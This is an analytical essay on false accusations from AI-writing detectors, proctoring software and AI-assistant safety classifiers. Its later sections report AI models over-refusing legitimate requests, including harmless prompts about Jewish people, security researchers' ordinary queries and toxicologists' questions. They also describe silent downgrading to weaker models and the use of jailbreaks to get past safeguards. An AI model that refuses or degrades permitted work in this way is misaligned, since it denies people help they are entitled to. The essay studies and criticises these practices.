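If x and y are the same for both groups, only one value of b satisfies the equation, so the groups must have equal base rates. The exception is a perfect detector, which gives every innocent person 0 and every guilty person 1, because both sides are then zero for any b.

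Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a detector can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Good detectors can get close enough that the remaining conflict affects few people. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's strictest setting wrongly flagged an average of 0.8% of people who applied before ChatGPT was released. If that rate applied to both groups, and the detector still caught 80% of AI users, 99.6% of the flagged international applicants and 98.4% of the flagged domestic ones would have used AI.

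When a detector is less accurate, someone has to choose which kind of fairness it should meet. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so mathematics cannot settle that choice. She also shows that if everyone flagged gets the same extra penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between groups by that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the example, an honest international applicant's chance of a wrongful penalty is 14.5 percentage points higher. For accusations of misconduct, equal false positive rates seem the better aim, because an honest student has no control over how many others in the group cheat.

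Schools often use flags to estimate how common cheating is, which can also lead to circular reasoning. If a detector wrongly flags one group more often, that group will appear to cheat more, and the apparent difference can then seem to justify the flags. The admissions data are less prone to this problem than most because Isley and colleagues could check the detector on essays from before ChatGPT.

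### Autistic writers

Moira Olmsted believed her formulaic style, which she connected with autism, had set off the detector. Chambers and Kelley tested whether this was a general pattern. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They then ran the posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to identify text from GPT-2.

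The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. To remove the difference in length, the researchers dropped posts under 300 words and cut the rest to 300. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

The difference is statistically significant but small, at about four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Predictability does not seem to explain it, because posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable (they had higher perplexity). Some people on the autism forums are not autistic and some on the general forums are, which would tend to hide part of any real difference. The posts date from 2010 to 2024, so AI may have written a few of the later ones.

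These results are hard to apply to schools. Park and colleagues' test included what appears to be the same OpenAI detector, and it flagged 93% of the academic manuscripts. If it is the same detector, the kind of text affected its results far more than any difference between writers that either study compared. The study of autistic writers therefore provides little evidence about how often a current detector would flag an autistic student's essay.

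Bias can affect who is suspected before anyone uses a detector. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The figures are self-reported and do not separate accusations that began with a detector from those that began with a teacher's suspicion.

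### Faces that exam software does not find

The clearest evidence that some groups are flagged more often than others comes from exam monitoring. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) examined Respondus Monitor reports on 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. They grouped the students by skin tone, using the photograph each student took at the start of the exam.

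| Average per exam | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Flags for a face missing from the frame | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

About four-fifths of the gap in flags between students with darker and lighter skin comes from flags for a missing face. The software has to find a face before it can assess what a student is doing. When it can't find one, it reports the student as absent, even if the student is sitting in full view. Women with darker skin received the most flags.

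The researchers then watched the 298 surviving sets of exam videos. They found possible cheating by 12 students, none of them Black, and no significant difference in cheating between skin tones. Students in every group left the frame or covered their faces at similar rates. Twelve cases are too few to compare cheating precisely, and the reviewers inevitably saw the students' skin. Still, if behaviour had differed enough to produce five times as many flags, they should have seen the difference.

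Lighting may have contributed, since students with darker and medium skin were somewhat more likely to have the light behind or beside them. Asking students to move a lamp is reasonable but doesn't always help. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, whose exam software gave poor lighting as the reason it couldn't identify his face. He tried extra lights and then his bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment. He came to suspect that the real cause was his dark skin.

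The Louisville software also gave its lowest priority for review to eight of the 12 students who might have cheated. An instructor who followed its ranking would have spent more time on students with darker skin and still missed most of the suspicious cases.

The study covers one product at one university in 2020, and the company may have improved its software since. The study did not examine whether instructors treated students differently because of the flags. The university's records showed that instructors had used the software as supporting evidence in only three reported cases. Students whom nobody accuses may still be at a disadvantage, because instructors can set the software to interrupt the exam with a warning whenever it stops detecting their face.

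Disabled students face a related problem, because the software compares them with an idea of normal exam behaviour. Hybrid Pedagogy's *Our Bodies Encoded* says that eye tracking may flag students with nystagmus, which causes involuntary eye movements, and that restlessness linked to ADHD can also be flagged. The essay gives no error rates, but the problem is plausible because some of the behaviour that such software treats as suspicious is a symptom. A better camera would not help, because the software may track a student's eyes correctly and still wrongly treat their movement as suspicious.

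### Groups in the request and groups the user belongs to

The people mentioned in a request to an AI assistant may not include the person who sends it. A Christian student may ask about Judaism, and a Jewish programmer may ask only about code.

Al Hasan and Biswas gave 21 open-weight models both hateful and harmless prompts that mentioned different groups. In one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. The models handled hostile prompts about disability less reliably. Airavata, a small Indian model, gave harmful answers to 9.0% of the prompts that attacked people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model.

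These results don't show that Llama refuses Jewish users more often. But people presumably mention their own group more than others do, so a model that refuses more requests mentioning a group can refuse that group's members more often, even if it infers nothing about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant refuses 15% of harmless requests that mention Jewish people and 1% of other harmless requests. A user who mentions Jewish people in a fifth of her harmless requests would have 3.8% of all her harmless requests refused, compared with 1% for a user who never mentions them.

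One prompt in the study combines the two. Its writer says that Judaism is their heritage and that they are proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B declined to respond, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. The model may have reacted to the writer's identity or only to the word "Jewish", and one example is not enough to tell which. A researcher could test this by keeping the request the same and changing only what the writer says about themselves.

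The experiment that gave Claude Sonnet 5 different users' names and email addresses came close to this. Differences among ordinary people had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If those people had belonged to two equally large groups, the groups' averages could have differed by at most two points, though a smaller minority could have differed more from the rest. In the experiment that edited Llama's internal representation of its user, changing the user's gender reduced refusals of harmful requests no more than random changes did. Neither result suggests a large effect of identity, but the first experiment covered a single deployed model and a narrow set of requests, and the second covered requests that the model should refuse anyway.

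Occupation probably matters more, because it determines what people ask about. The models refused authorised requests from the student defenders because of the work they were doing, regardless of who they were. A nurse who asks about lethal doses or a chemist who asks about toxic gases might face the same problem, though how often this happens is unknown.

Chouldechova's equation shows why some inequality of this kind is hard to avoid. Suppose a safety classifier catches the same share of attackers in two groups, and its flags are equally reliable in both. When attackers are rare, its false positive rate in each group is almost proportional to the group's base rate. If one in 1,000 people who ask about malware is an attacker, compared with one in 100,000 people who ask about spreadsheets, the classifier must flag innocent people who ask about malware about 100 times as often as innocent people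 who ask about spreadsheets.

The company could choose equal false positive rates instead, but then almost all the flags on spreadsheet users would be wrong. If half of the flags on malware questions were right, only about 1% of those on spreadsheet questions would be. In practice a company will probably accept more errors where it expects more attackers. Innocent security workers are then wrongly flagged more often than other people, both because each malware question is more likely to be wrongly flagged and because they ask many more of them.

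Companies could measure this with a version of Garland's audit. They would collect requests known to be innocent from people in different occupations and publish how often the assistant refused each group. The cyber-defence contest provided such requests from student defenders, but it had no comparison group from another occupation.

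## How a flag becomes a false accusation

A flag harms a student only when somebody acts on it. Universities usually place several people between the detector and the penalty, and many tell staff not to rely on a score alone. Students are still falsely accused because these people often have no better evidence than the detector used and then ask the student to provide some.

### Asking ChatGPT

In May 2023 an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to NBC 5's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*, he said he had tested each paper twice and ChatGPT's replies had indicated that it wrote every one. He emailed the class that they would all receive an incomplete grade.

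ChatGPT had no way to check whether it had written a text. It generates a plausible reply when asked, and it will claim to have written text that a human wrote. A test that returns yes for every paper has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%, so the teacher can't learn anything from a yes, even by repeating the test.

Early reports said students had failed the class and lost their diplomas. Texas A&M University-Commerce denied both, though some students received a temporary "X" grade while the instructor looked into their work. The university said it had exonerated several students, one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) reported that the instructor later reversed his position. The one admission doesn't show that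 his method worked, because it would have flagged that student whether or not they had used ChatGPT.

### Can teachers recognise AI writing?

Most readers who rely on their own judgement are only a little better than chance at telling AI text from human text. Fiedler and Döpke tested 63 university lecturers on excerpts resembling German theses. According to *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, the lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human texts for AI.

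A few people are far better at recognising AI-written text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment with five people who regularly used language models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 non-fiction articles, and paraphrasing the AI texts did not fool them.

Practice with feedback seems to help people recognise AI writing. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a human had written. One group learned immediately whether each answer was right, while the other got no feedback until the end. The participants began with mistaken ideas about AI style, and immediate feedback helped to correct them. Teachers seldom get feedback like this. If a teacher suspects an honest student of using AI, she can't easily tell the student's denial from a lie, so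 she may never find out that her idea of AI writing is wrong.

Suspicion can also do harm without any accusation. In the experiment by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers rated each essay on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". GPTZero had labelled half of the essays AI-written. The officers could pick out the AI essay from a pair about 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.70). Of the essays they rated as more likely AI than human, GPTZero had labelled 32% human.

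The published figures imply that the officers suspected AI essays about twice as often as human ones. A larger share of their suspicions would be wrong where fewer people use AI. If AI had written only one essay in ten, about four in five of their suspicions would have been wrong.

The officers also rated each essay's quality on a six-point scale. After adjusting for a separate measure of quality and for the applicant's background, the researchers found that each step up the suspicion scale was associated with a quality rating about 0.1 points lower, while GPTZero's label made no detectable difference. An honest applicant whose essay looked machine-made apparently lost about as much as one who had used AI. Officers may also have suspected some essays because they found them dull, which could explain part of the link. The programme had no systematic process for investigating AI use, so applicants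 whom officers marked down on suspicion would never have known.

### What a human reviewer adds

Showing a reader the detector's score can make their judgement less independent. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system even when it is wrong. One remedy it suggests is withholding the software's decision until people have made their own.

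People may also trust software selectively. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) cites Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), who found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more when these agreed with their own judgement. If teachers are similar, a teacher who already suspects a student will take a high score as confirmation and may dismiss a low one.

Other staff pass on scores they don't believe. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a 55-point gap between the share of faculty who follow the detector procedures their institution requires and the share who have confidence in them.

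Human review corrects automated errors when the reviewer has something new to look at. California's bar examiners watched the flagged videos and dropped most of the cases. But a lecturer who rereads a flagged essay has only the text the detector analysed, and its plain style may lead both to the same wrong conclusion.

### Six thousand referrals

Australian Catholic University (ACU) had a written review procedure. According to *Academic Integrity at ACU*, a lecturer lodges a case with supporting evidence, such as the Turnitin report and a screenshot of the file's properties. An Academic Integrity Officer examines the case and contacts the student only after agreeing that there is evidence of misconduct. ACU's *Introducing SAMMS* warned staff that the officer might dismiss a case with too little evidence. Penalties range from compulsory training to revocation of a degree.

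*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and indicated that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation and had immediately dismissed any that rested only on the AI detector.

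Broadley also said that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI, which is hard to reconcile with the documents. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 did not. Even if the university confirmed a breach in all 600, and those made up half of the total, it confirmed only about 1,200 breaches, or one for every five referrals. So either most referrals ended without a confirmed breach, or the share that concerned AI was lower than the documents state.

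The dismissals do not give a rate of false accusation either, because the university may have dismissed cases against some guilty students for lack of proof and penalised some innocent ones.

A slow review can do damage even if it reaches the right answer. ACU took six months to clear Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, and in the meantime her transcript read "results withheld". She is convinced this was part of the reason she did not get a graduate position. Broadley conceded that investigations had not always been timely and said the university regretted the effect on some students. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it, according to the documents.

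Lack of staff time explains part of this. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by the University of Melbourne student magazine Farrago, quotes a marker who is paid for 30 minutes per essay. The marker said that properly checking whether AI wrote an essay takes about two hours, and that the backlog of cases ran to months.

### Explaining the score

ACU asked Madeleine to write down why she thought "this might have happened". At Melbourne, Turnitin had rated a student's essay more than 50% AI-generated, and the hearing lasted about five minutes. The only question asked was whether the student could think of any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated.

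At this point, a probability becomes a presumption of guilt. Both questions require the student to explain away the score, but an innocent student has no idea why the software produced it. The Melbourne student recalled the official saying that the technology was known to be unreliable. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

Asking for drafts is more reasonable, but missing drafts prove little. Suppose a panel hears 200 cases and half of the students used AI.

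| | Has drafts | Has no drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 10 | 90 |
| Did not use AI | 40 | 60 |

Only 20% of the students with drafts used AI, so having drafts is good evidence of innocence. Of the students without drafts, 60% used AI, which is not much more than the 50% the panel started with. If the panel found against everyone who had no drafts, 60 of its 150 findings would be wrong.

In April 2025, Kelsey Auman's professor told her that the detector had scored three of her assignments, dating back to February, at 60%, 67% and 97%. Auman, a public-health student at the University at Buffalo, cleared herself with screenshots of the browser history from her research and graduated in May. In Buckley's *'Why would I cheat': UB student calls for end to cheating software*, she says she does not know what she would have done without the screenshots.

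Auman's petition, *Disable Turnitin AI Detection at UB*, gathered 1,366 signatures. It claims that professors flagged up to half a class at a time and that the university told them to start misconduct proceedings at scores of 35% to 45%. The university says its standard is a preponderance of evidence (guilt is more likely than not) and that instructors need evidence beyond the detector's score. Both accounts could be true if a score was enough to open a case but not to decide it, though Auman would still have had to produce her browser history.

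Some requests for proof were intrusive. ACU's officers asked students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. A paramedic student whose essay had scored 84% said students comply because they fear having to repeat a unit. The student handed over dozens of pages and asked to see the university's additional evidence. The university sent back the same essay without the detector's highlighting.

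Innocent students may have reason to confess. Suppose a student who admits to using AI loses 10 marks, while one who contests the charge has a 20% chance of losing 70. Contesting means losing 14 marks on average, plus weeks of worry, so confessing is the better option. The Texas students who agreed to write a new assignment may have reasoned like this, or they may have used ChatGPT. A school that counts every confession as a success for its detector can't distinguish innocent students who confessed from those who used AI.

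### What accusations cost

Many students worry about false accusations. In a YouGov poll of British students, 75% of those who used AI felt some stress about detectors wrongly flagging their work, according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face 'AI Detector Anxiety'* (2026). The figure was 81% for international students and 74% for domestic ones. In Australia, 52% of students listed being wrongly accused of cheating among their top three fears about AI, according to Times Higher Education's *AI 'double-edged sword' increases anxiety among students*.

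Studiosity, which sells student support and promotes an alternative to detection, commissioned both polls. "Some level of stress" also includes mild stress. *Gen AI Survey 2026* (2026), from the British think tank HEPI, also found particular anxiety about false accusation.

Formal cases are much less common than the fear of them. UNSW, a university in Sydney, recorded 530 cases of AI misuse in 2024, up from 166 the year before. Its misconduct cases of all kinds equalled about 2.8% of the student population, which puts the AI cases at roughly 0.7%. These counts do not measure false accusations, because they include guilty students and leave out informal penalties such as Ailsa Ostovitz's lost marks.

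Students who face a formal case can be severely distressed. Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, surveyed 771 students at two Australian universities. The 22 who said they had been under investigation filled in a questionnaire about how they felt at the time. More than half recalled extremely severe anxiety, a level that about 2% of the general population reaches, and half recalled severe depression. Only three were in the normal range on depression, anxiety and stress. Students described more distress when the process took a long time, and one moved back in with family because of the anxiety.

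The sample is tiny, and the students were recalling how they felt months or years earlier. The sample covers every kind of misconduct and does not separate the innocent from the guilty, so the results are about the effects of being investigated, whether or not the charge was true.

Students also change how they write. One respondent to Studiosity's international survey reported avoiding certain words, phrases and persuasive techniques because of their new associations. Like Ostovitz's rewriting, this may lower a detector's score without improving the essay.

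*Accused* (Gorichanaz, 2023) analysed 49 Reddit posts by students accused of using ChatGPT, most of whom said the allegations were false. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (DeVito, Vallala and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,199 Reddit posts about AI in education and found that students often expressed distress over false accusations, while teachers worried more about job security and cheating.

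*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) examines the emotions expressed in 3,789 posts. Posts that mentioned detectors were 13 percentage points more likely to express negative emotion than the rest. The gap was 19 points in student forums, but only 204 of the posts came from those forums. A language model labelled the emotions, and two human coders who checked a sample agreed only moderately with each other about which posts were negative. Detectors may not be the cause of the negative emotion, since people often mention them because an accusation has already upset them.

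None of these studies can show how common false accusations are. Students who feel wronged have more reason to post than those whose teachers quickly accepted an explanation, and some guilty students will claim to be innocent. Nobody knows how many accused students never post, so the 49 accounts could represent anywhere from a hundred accusations to a hundred thousand.

### When the suspicion is right

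In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave 86 students a take-home midterm and trusted them not to consult anything. They averaged 96 out of 100, while his earlier classes had averaged between 65 and 80 on exams he considers easier. Many students proved one result with the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it the questions. He then announced a supervised final. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or skipped the exam, and the other 59 averaged 49.

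In *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, Topaz and Bahl (2026) tested whether innocent explanations such as exam nerves or a harder final could account for the scores. If so, students who did well on the midterm should still have tended to do well on the final, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The correlation was 0.06. Midterm answers that were not the students' own would explain this, but so would a final that tested very different skills.

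The scores can't show which students cheated, if any did. Serrano publicly concluded that at least 50 had, but he voided the midterm for everyone and made the final worth 80% of the course grade. He therefore didn't have to prove that any particular student had cheated, though any honest students also lost their midterm marks.

Undetected cheating also has victims. A student who honestly scored 80 on that midterm would have matched the best average of Serrano's earlier classes but been far below this class's median of about 98. For *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, Nowak (2026) interviewed ten staff who served on misconduct panels at the University of York. He describes misconduct as unfair, notes the concern that it discredits degrees, and reports a consensus among researchers that universities never sanction most of it.

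Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, who analysed survey data on students' AI use, expects misuse to increase and called it a "very serious challenge" (The Star, *'Very serious': Researchers sound alarm over AI misuse at university*, 2026). After a student won his suit against Adelphi University, Jim Samuel of Rutgers University told Newsday that it is usually hard to be sure a person has used AI, but that it would be very counter-productive if students learned they could get top grades by using it.

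Some researchers therefore want to keep detectors but limit what they decide. *Argus* (2026) describes a tool that ranks programming students by how suspicious their work looks and gives staff the specific reasons. In spring 2026 those students recorded 381,748 changes to their code, far more than staff could read. *Argus* accepts that the tool will miss some cheats, arguing that a missed case harms only that student's learning. The Brown midterm suggests that it also harms other students wherever grades are used to compare them.

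*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends comparing take-home work with writing done under supervision, and argues that institutions should agree on how to use detectors instead of leaving the decision to each instructor. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 55 policy documents, mainly from Britain and other English-speaking countries. Of the 23 that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them, five accepted them only as an indicator, and one required them.

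### Does detection deter cheating?

A detector that seldom catches anyone could still be worth having if it discourages cheating. The best evidence for this concerns older kinds of cheating. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive classes after their school introduced plagiarism-detection software and penalties. At the University of Botswana, warning students about Turnitin reduced plagiarism only from 20.5% to 16.2%.

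Tabach's experiment found almost no effect from a warning about AI detection. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces with a chatbot available, and 12 of them read a notice that an AI detector would analyse their work. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of the chatbot's text, the warned writers averaged 0.95 and the others 0.98. But the writers were allowed to use the chatbot and had nothing at stake, so students facing a real penalty might behave differently. Tabach also points out that people know how to avoid plagiarism but few know what a detector treats as AI writing, so a warning could frighten honest students without telling them what to do.

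Supervision seems to have a larger effect. Topaz and Bahl describe a comparison of 648 students in two online courses, where average exam scores were 13.5 and 18.6 percentage points lower with webcam monitoring than in earlier terms without it. The researchers who ran the comparison attributed the difference to less cheating, though the stress of being on camera may have contributed. Some universities are returning to in-person exams, which avoid the need to infer authorship from a text. Princeton scheduled 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later.

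## What assistants do when they suspect a user

A university that suspects a student usually has to open a case or drop the matter. A company that runs an AI assistant has many responses in between, and an innocent user may never notice some of them. The table lists these responses roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What an innocent user loses | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | A little time, and some privacy | Yes |
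| Answer in part | The missing detail | Only if the assistant admits leaving something out |
| Refuse | The answer | Yes, but often not why |
| Slow the answer for a check | Time | Only if a notice appears |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Quality, and sometimes money | Only if the company discloses the switch |
| Check every request on the account | Time, on unrelated work too | Often, but not which requests caused it |
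| Suspend access | The tool, and perhaps work in progress | Yes |
| Report to the authorities | Privacy, and possibly safety | Perhaps not until the police arrive |

The ranking is rough, since a short delay does less harm than a refusal. How long a response lasts also matters, because a refusal affects one request, while account-level checks can slow down work that nobody found suspicious.

### Presuming good faith

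Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to give users the benefit of the doubt. Claude's constitution treats assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a form of excessive caution. The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, listed "assume best intentions" as a default in 2024. In one example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should answer even though a thief could use the same information, and OpenAI could still act against the account of someone who misused it.

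These rules apply to the model that writes the answers, but not to the classifiers and account-level checks around it, which both companies have set to flag many harmless requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies caution in security work on the grounds that defenders and attackers can send the same request.

Inside the conversation, good faith also does not cover users who announce a plan to hurt someone, or requests for help with the most dangerous tasks.

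### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards an answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, which reduces the need to guess at the user's intent. Suppose someone asks how to ignite a pyrotechnic material, and three possible answers get these invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
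| General explanation with safety advice | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training on such scores teaches the model to give everyone the general explanation, so it doesn't have to decide whether a user is a stage technician or an arsonist. The technician gets less than they wanted but more than a refusal.

A partial answer works when the useful information can be separated from the dangerous information. For example, an assistant can explain why a nerve agent kills without explaining how to make one. In computer security, the same information is often both useful and dangerous. A defender may need a working exploit to test a patch. If a general explanation scores only 0.15 because it barely helps that defender, and full details are too unsafe to score higher, the model will learn to give the almost useless explanation.

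OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the coding model complies fully with low-risk requests that could serve attack or defence. For high-risk ones, such as complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning, it gives the most helpful answer it can without the risky details. Professional security testers need those techniques for authorised work, so OpenAI offers fuller access to people it has verified.

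The method also does little when a dangerous user asks for information that is normally harmless. Any reasonable scoring would rate instructions for whittling a knife as safe, so OpenAI kept a separate rule for users who say they want to hurt someone.

An attacker can also divide a project into requests that each look safe. OpenAI studied serious cyber threats and concluded that they are best assessed as whole campaigns, not single actions. A reward based on one answer can't account for the others in a campaign, so a company worried about campaigns has a reason to track accounts as well. Tracking accounts involves judging the user again, which safe-completions were meant to make less important.

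A partial answer is also easy to mistake for a complete one. A beginner who gets a general account of how to secure a server may not know that the model left out the most important step. If the model disclosed the omission in a sentence, the beginner could look elsewhere, and in most cases this would reduce safety very little.

### A tutor that gives hints

PeteChat, a course assistant built at Purdue University, responds to the content of a question without judging the student's character. *Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how its designers planned this. Instructors tag their assignments in the system, which compares each question with the assignments still open for submission. If a question resembles one of them, PeteChat withholds the complete solution and gives step-by-step hints that follow the instructor's method, along with a reminder of the university's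 academic integrity rules. If the student keeps asking, it offers to explain the underlying concepts or suggests going to office hours.

The designers had studied 31 conversations from autumn 2025, when an earlier version had no such restrictions and sometimes gave full solutions. About 10 of the students' 142 messages sought a direct answer, and about 19 tested what the system would do. A system that judged students' character would have had to work out which of them meant to cheat. The redesigned system gives the same hints to a student who wants to copy and to one who is stuck.

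A false match does little harm to an innocent student. Someone revising with an old problem that resembles this week's homework gets hints instead of a worked solution. An on-screen reminder suggests why, and the student doesn't have to defend themselves. But Li and colleagues report no results on how often PeteChat makes false matches or whether students learn more from it. Students can also take the question to another chatbot. Teaching assistants told the researchers that students often paste advice from them straight into ChatGPT.

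An instructor tells PeteChat which questions are off limits and until when. This gives it an advantage over general assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, because nobody can give them a list of the servers that someone is about to attack.

### The safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. When the biology classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that legitimate research often looks similar to weapons work. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

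By design, the classifier blocked many requests that Anthropic considered harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these probably benign requests the "safety margin" and explains its use in cybersecurity. If the company set the threshold exactly where harmful requests begin, any small misjudgement by the classifier would let one through. It sets the threshold lower, so only requests that look very clearly safe pass. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

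The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for one narrow kind of request, so a user who gets slightly past the threshold may reach only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

An episode in June shows how this affects legitimate users. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. It found that several weaker models could do the same things and considered the work routine defence, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic accepted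 that this classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Security researchers had complained about the safeguards from the start. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, saying that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post. Another specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a block.

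Anthropic says it blocked biology broadly so that it could release Fable 5 earlier, and that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This is a fair defence against the charge that users were worse off than they would have been with a delay, because biologists would have had no access to Fable 5 in June either way and programmers gained it. The defence is weaker against the charge that Anthropic could have built a more precise classifier before launch, since it built one within about two months.

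On August 7 the company announced that change. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and had asked outside and internal experts to comment. It then prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, so the new classifier lets through at least that share of the requests that triggered a fallback under the old one.

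The figure is not a false positive rate, and Anthropic did not give the counts needed to calculate one. The improvement mainly helped clinicians and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Fable 5 still falls back when asked about virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic says it is not yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic also defines a false positive as a flag on content that the classifier was not supposed to block, whereas the rest of this subject counts the innocent people who are flagged. The classifier is supposed to block a toxicologist's question about a poison, so sending her to a weaker model counts as a success even if she is trying to find an antidote. A classifier could do this to every innocent toxicologist and still have no false positives by Anthropic's definition. Counted by person, its false positive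 rate among them would be 100%.

### What happens after a fallback

A fallback to a weaker model can last beyond the request that caused it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes this for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If they do, the classifier may flag the conversation again because the original message is still in it, though editing that message often helps.

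The user may not have written the suspicious text. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Someone who asks for a summary of a news article about a cyber attack could be switched to a weaker model because of the article. They would see a notice about the switch, but they may look for the cause in their own question and not find it.

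Users may also have to pay for blocked requests. When a classifier blocks a request before Claude writes anything, Anthropic charges for it if the block was for biology, frontier language model development, or distillation (here, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning), but not if it was for cybersecurity. If a classifier stops an answer midway, the user pays for the request and the part already written. With automatic switching on, the user also pays for the weaker model's answer at that model's price, but a credit covers the cost of having that model process the conversation afresh.

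Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker looking for a gap may try thousands of rewordings, and charging for each one makes the search more expensive, while an innocent user pays for only a few. Anthropic also says its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026, but it doesn't give the rates. The toxicologist pays for a blocked question every time she does her job, yet the rates leave her out if Anthropic uses the same definition as for Fable 5.

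According to the same page, Anthropic is starting to consider "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks. That could help a toxicologist with a long, harmless record, but it might do nothing for a new user or one whose record contains old false flags. The company does not list the signals, so users can't tell which group they are in.

### Silent and disclosed downgrading

A fallback does more harm if the user doesn't know about it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, it warned that it might route requests with elevated cyber risk to an older model, GPT-5.2. The warning appeared near the end of *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) and gave no estimate of how many requests or users "some requests" meant.

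People could easily miss at first that OpenAI had rerouted their requests. In *Ask HN* (2026), a customer on an expensive plan describes working with Codex on February 12 until it suddenly became slower and felt different that afternoon. After turning on detailed logs, the customer found that GPT-5.2 had produced a completed response. The customer had already verified their identity with OpenAI. Only the customer's description of events is available, and the log does not show why the system switched models.

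OpenAI had not yet finished the notices that would tell users they had been rerouted. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum, a user quoted a message saying that OpenAI planned to add notifications to all versions of Codex. Other users attributed some of the flags to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, that by the end of April a rerouted user saw a notice and could also find the model's name in the logs.

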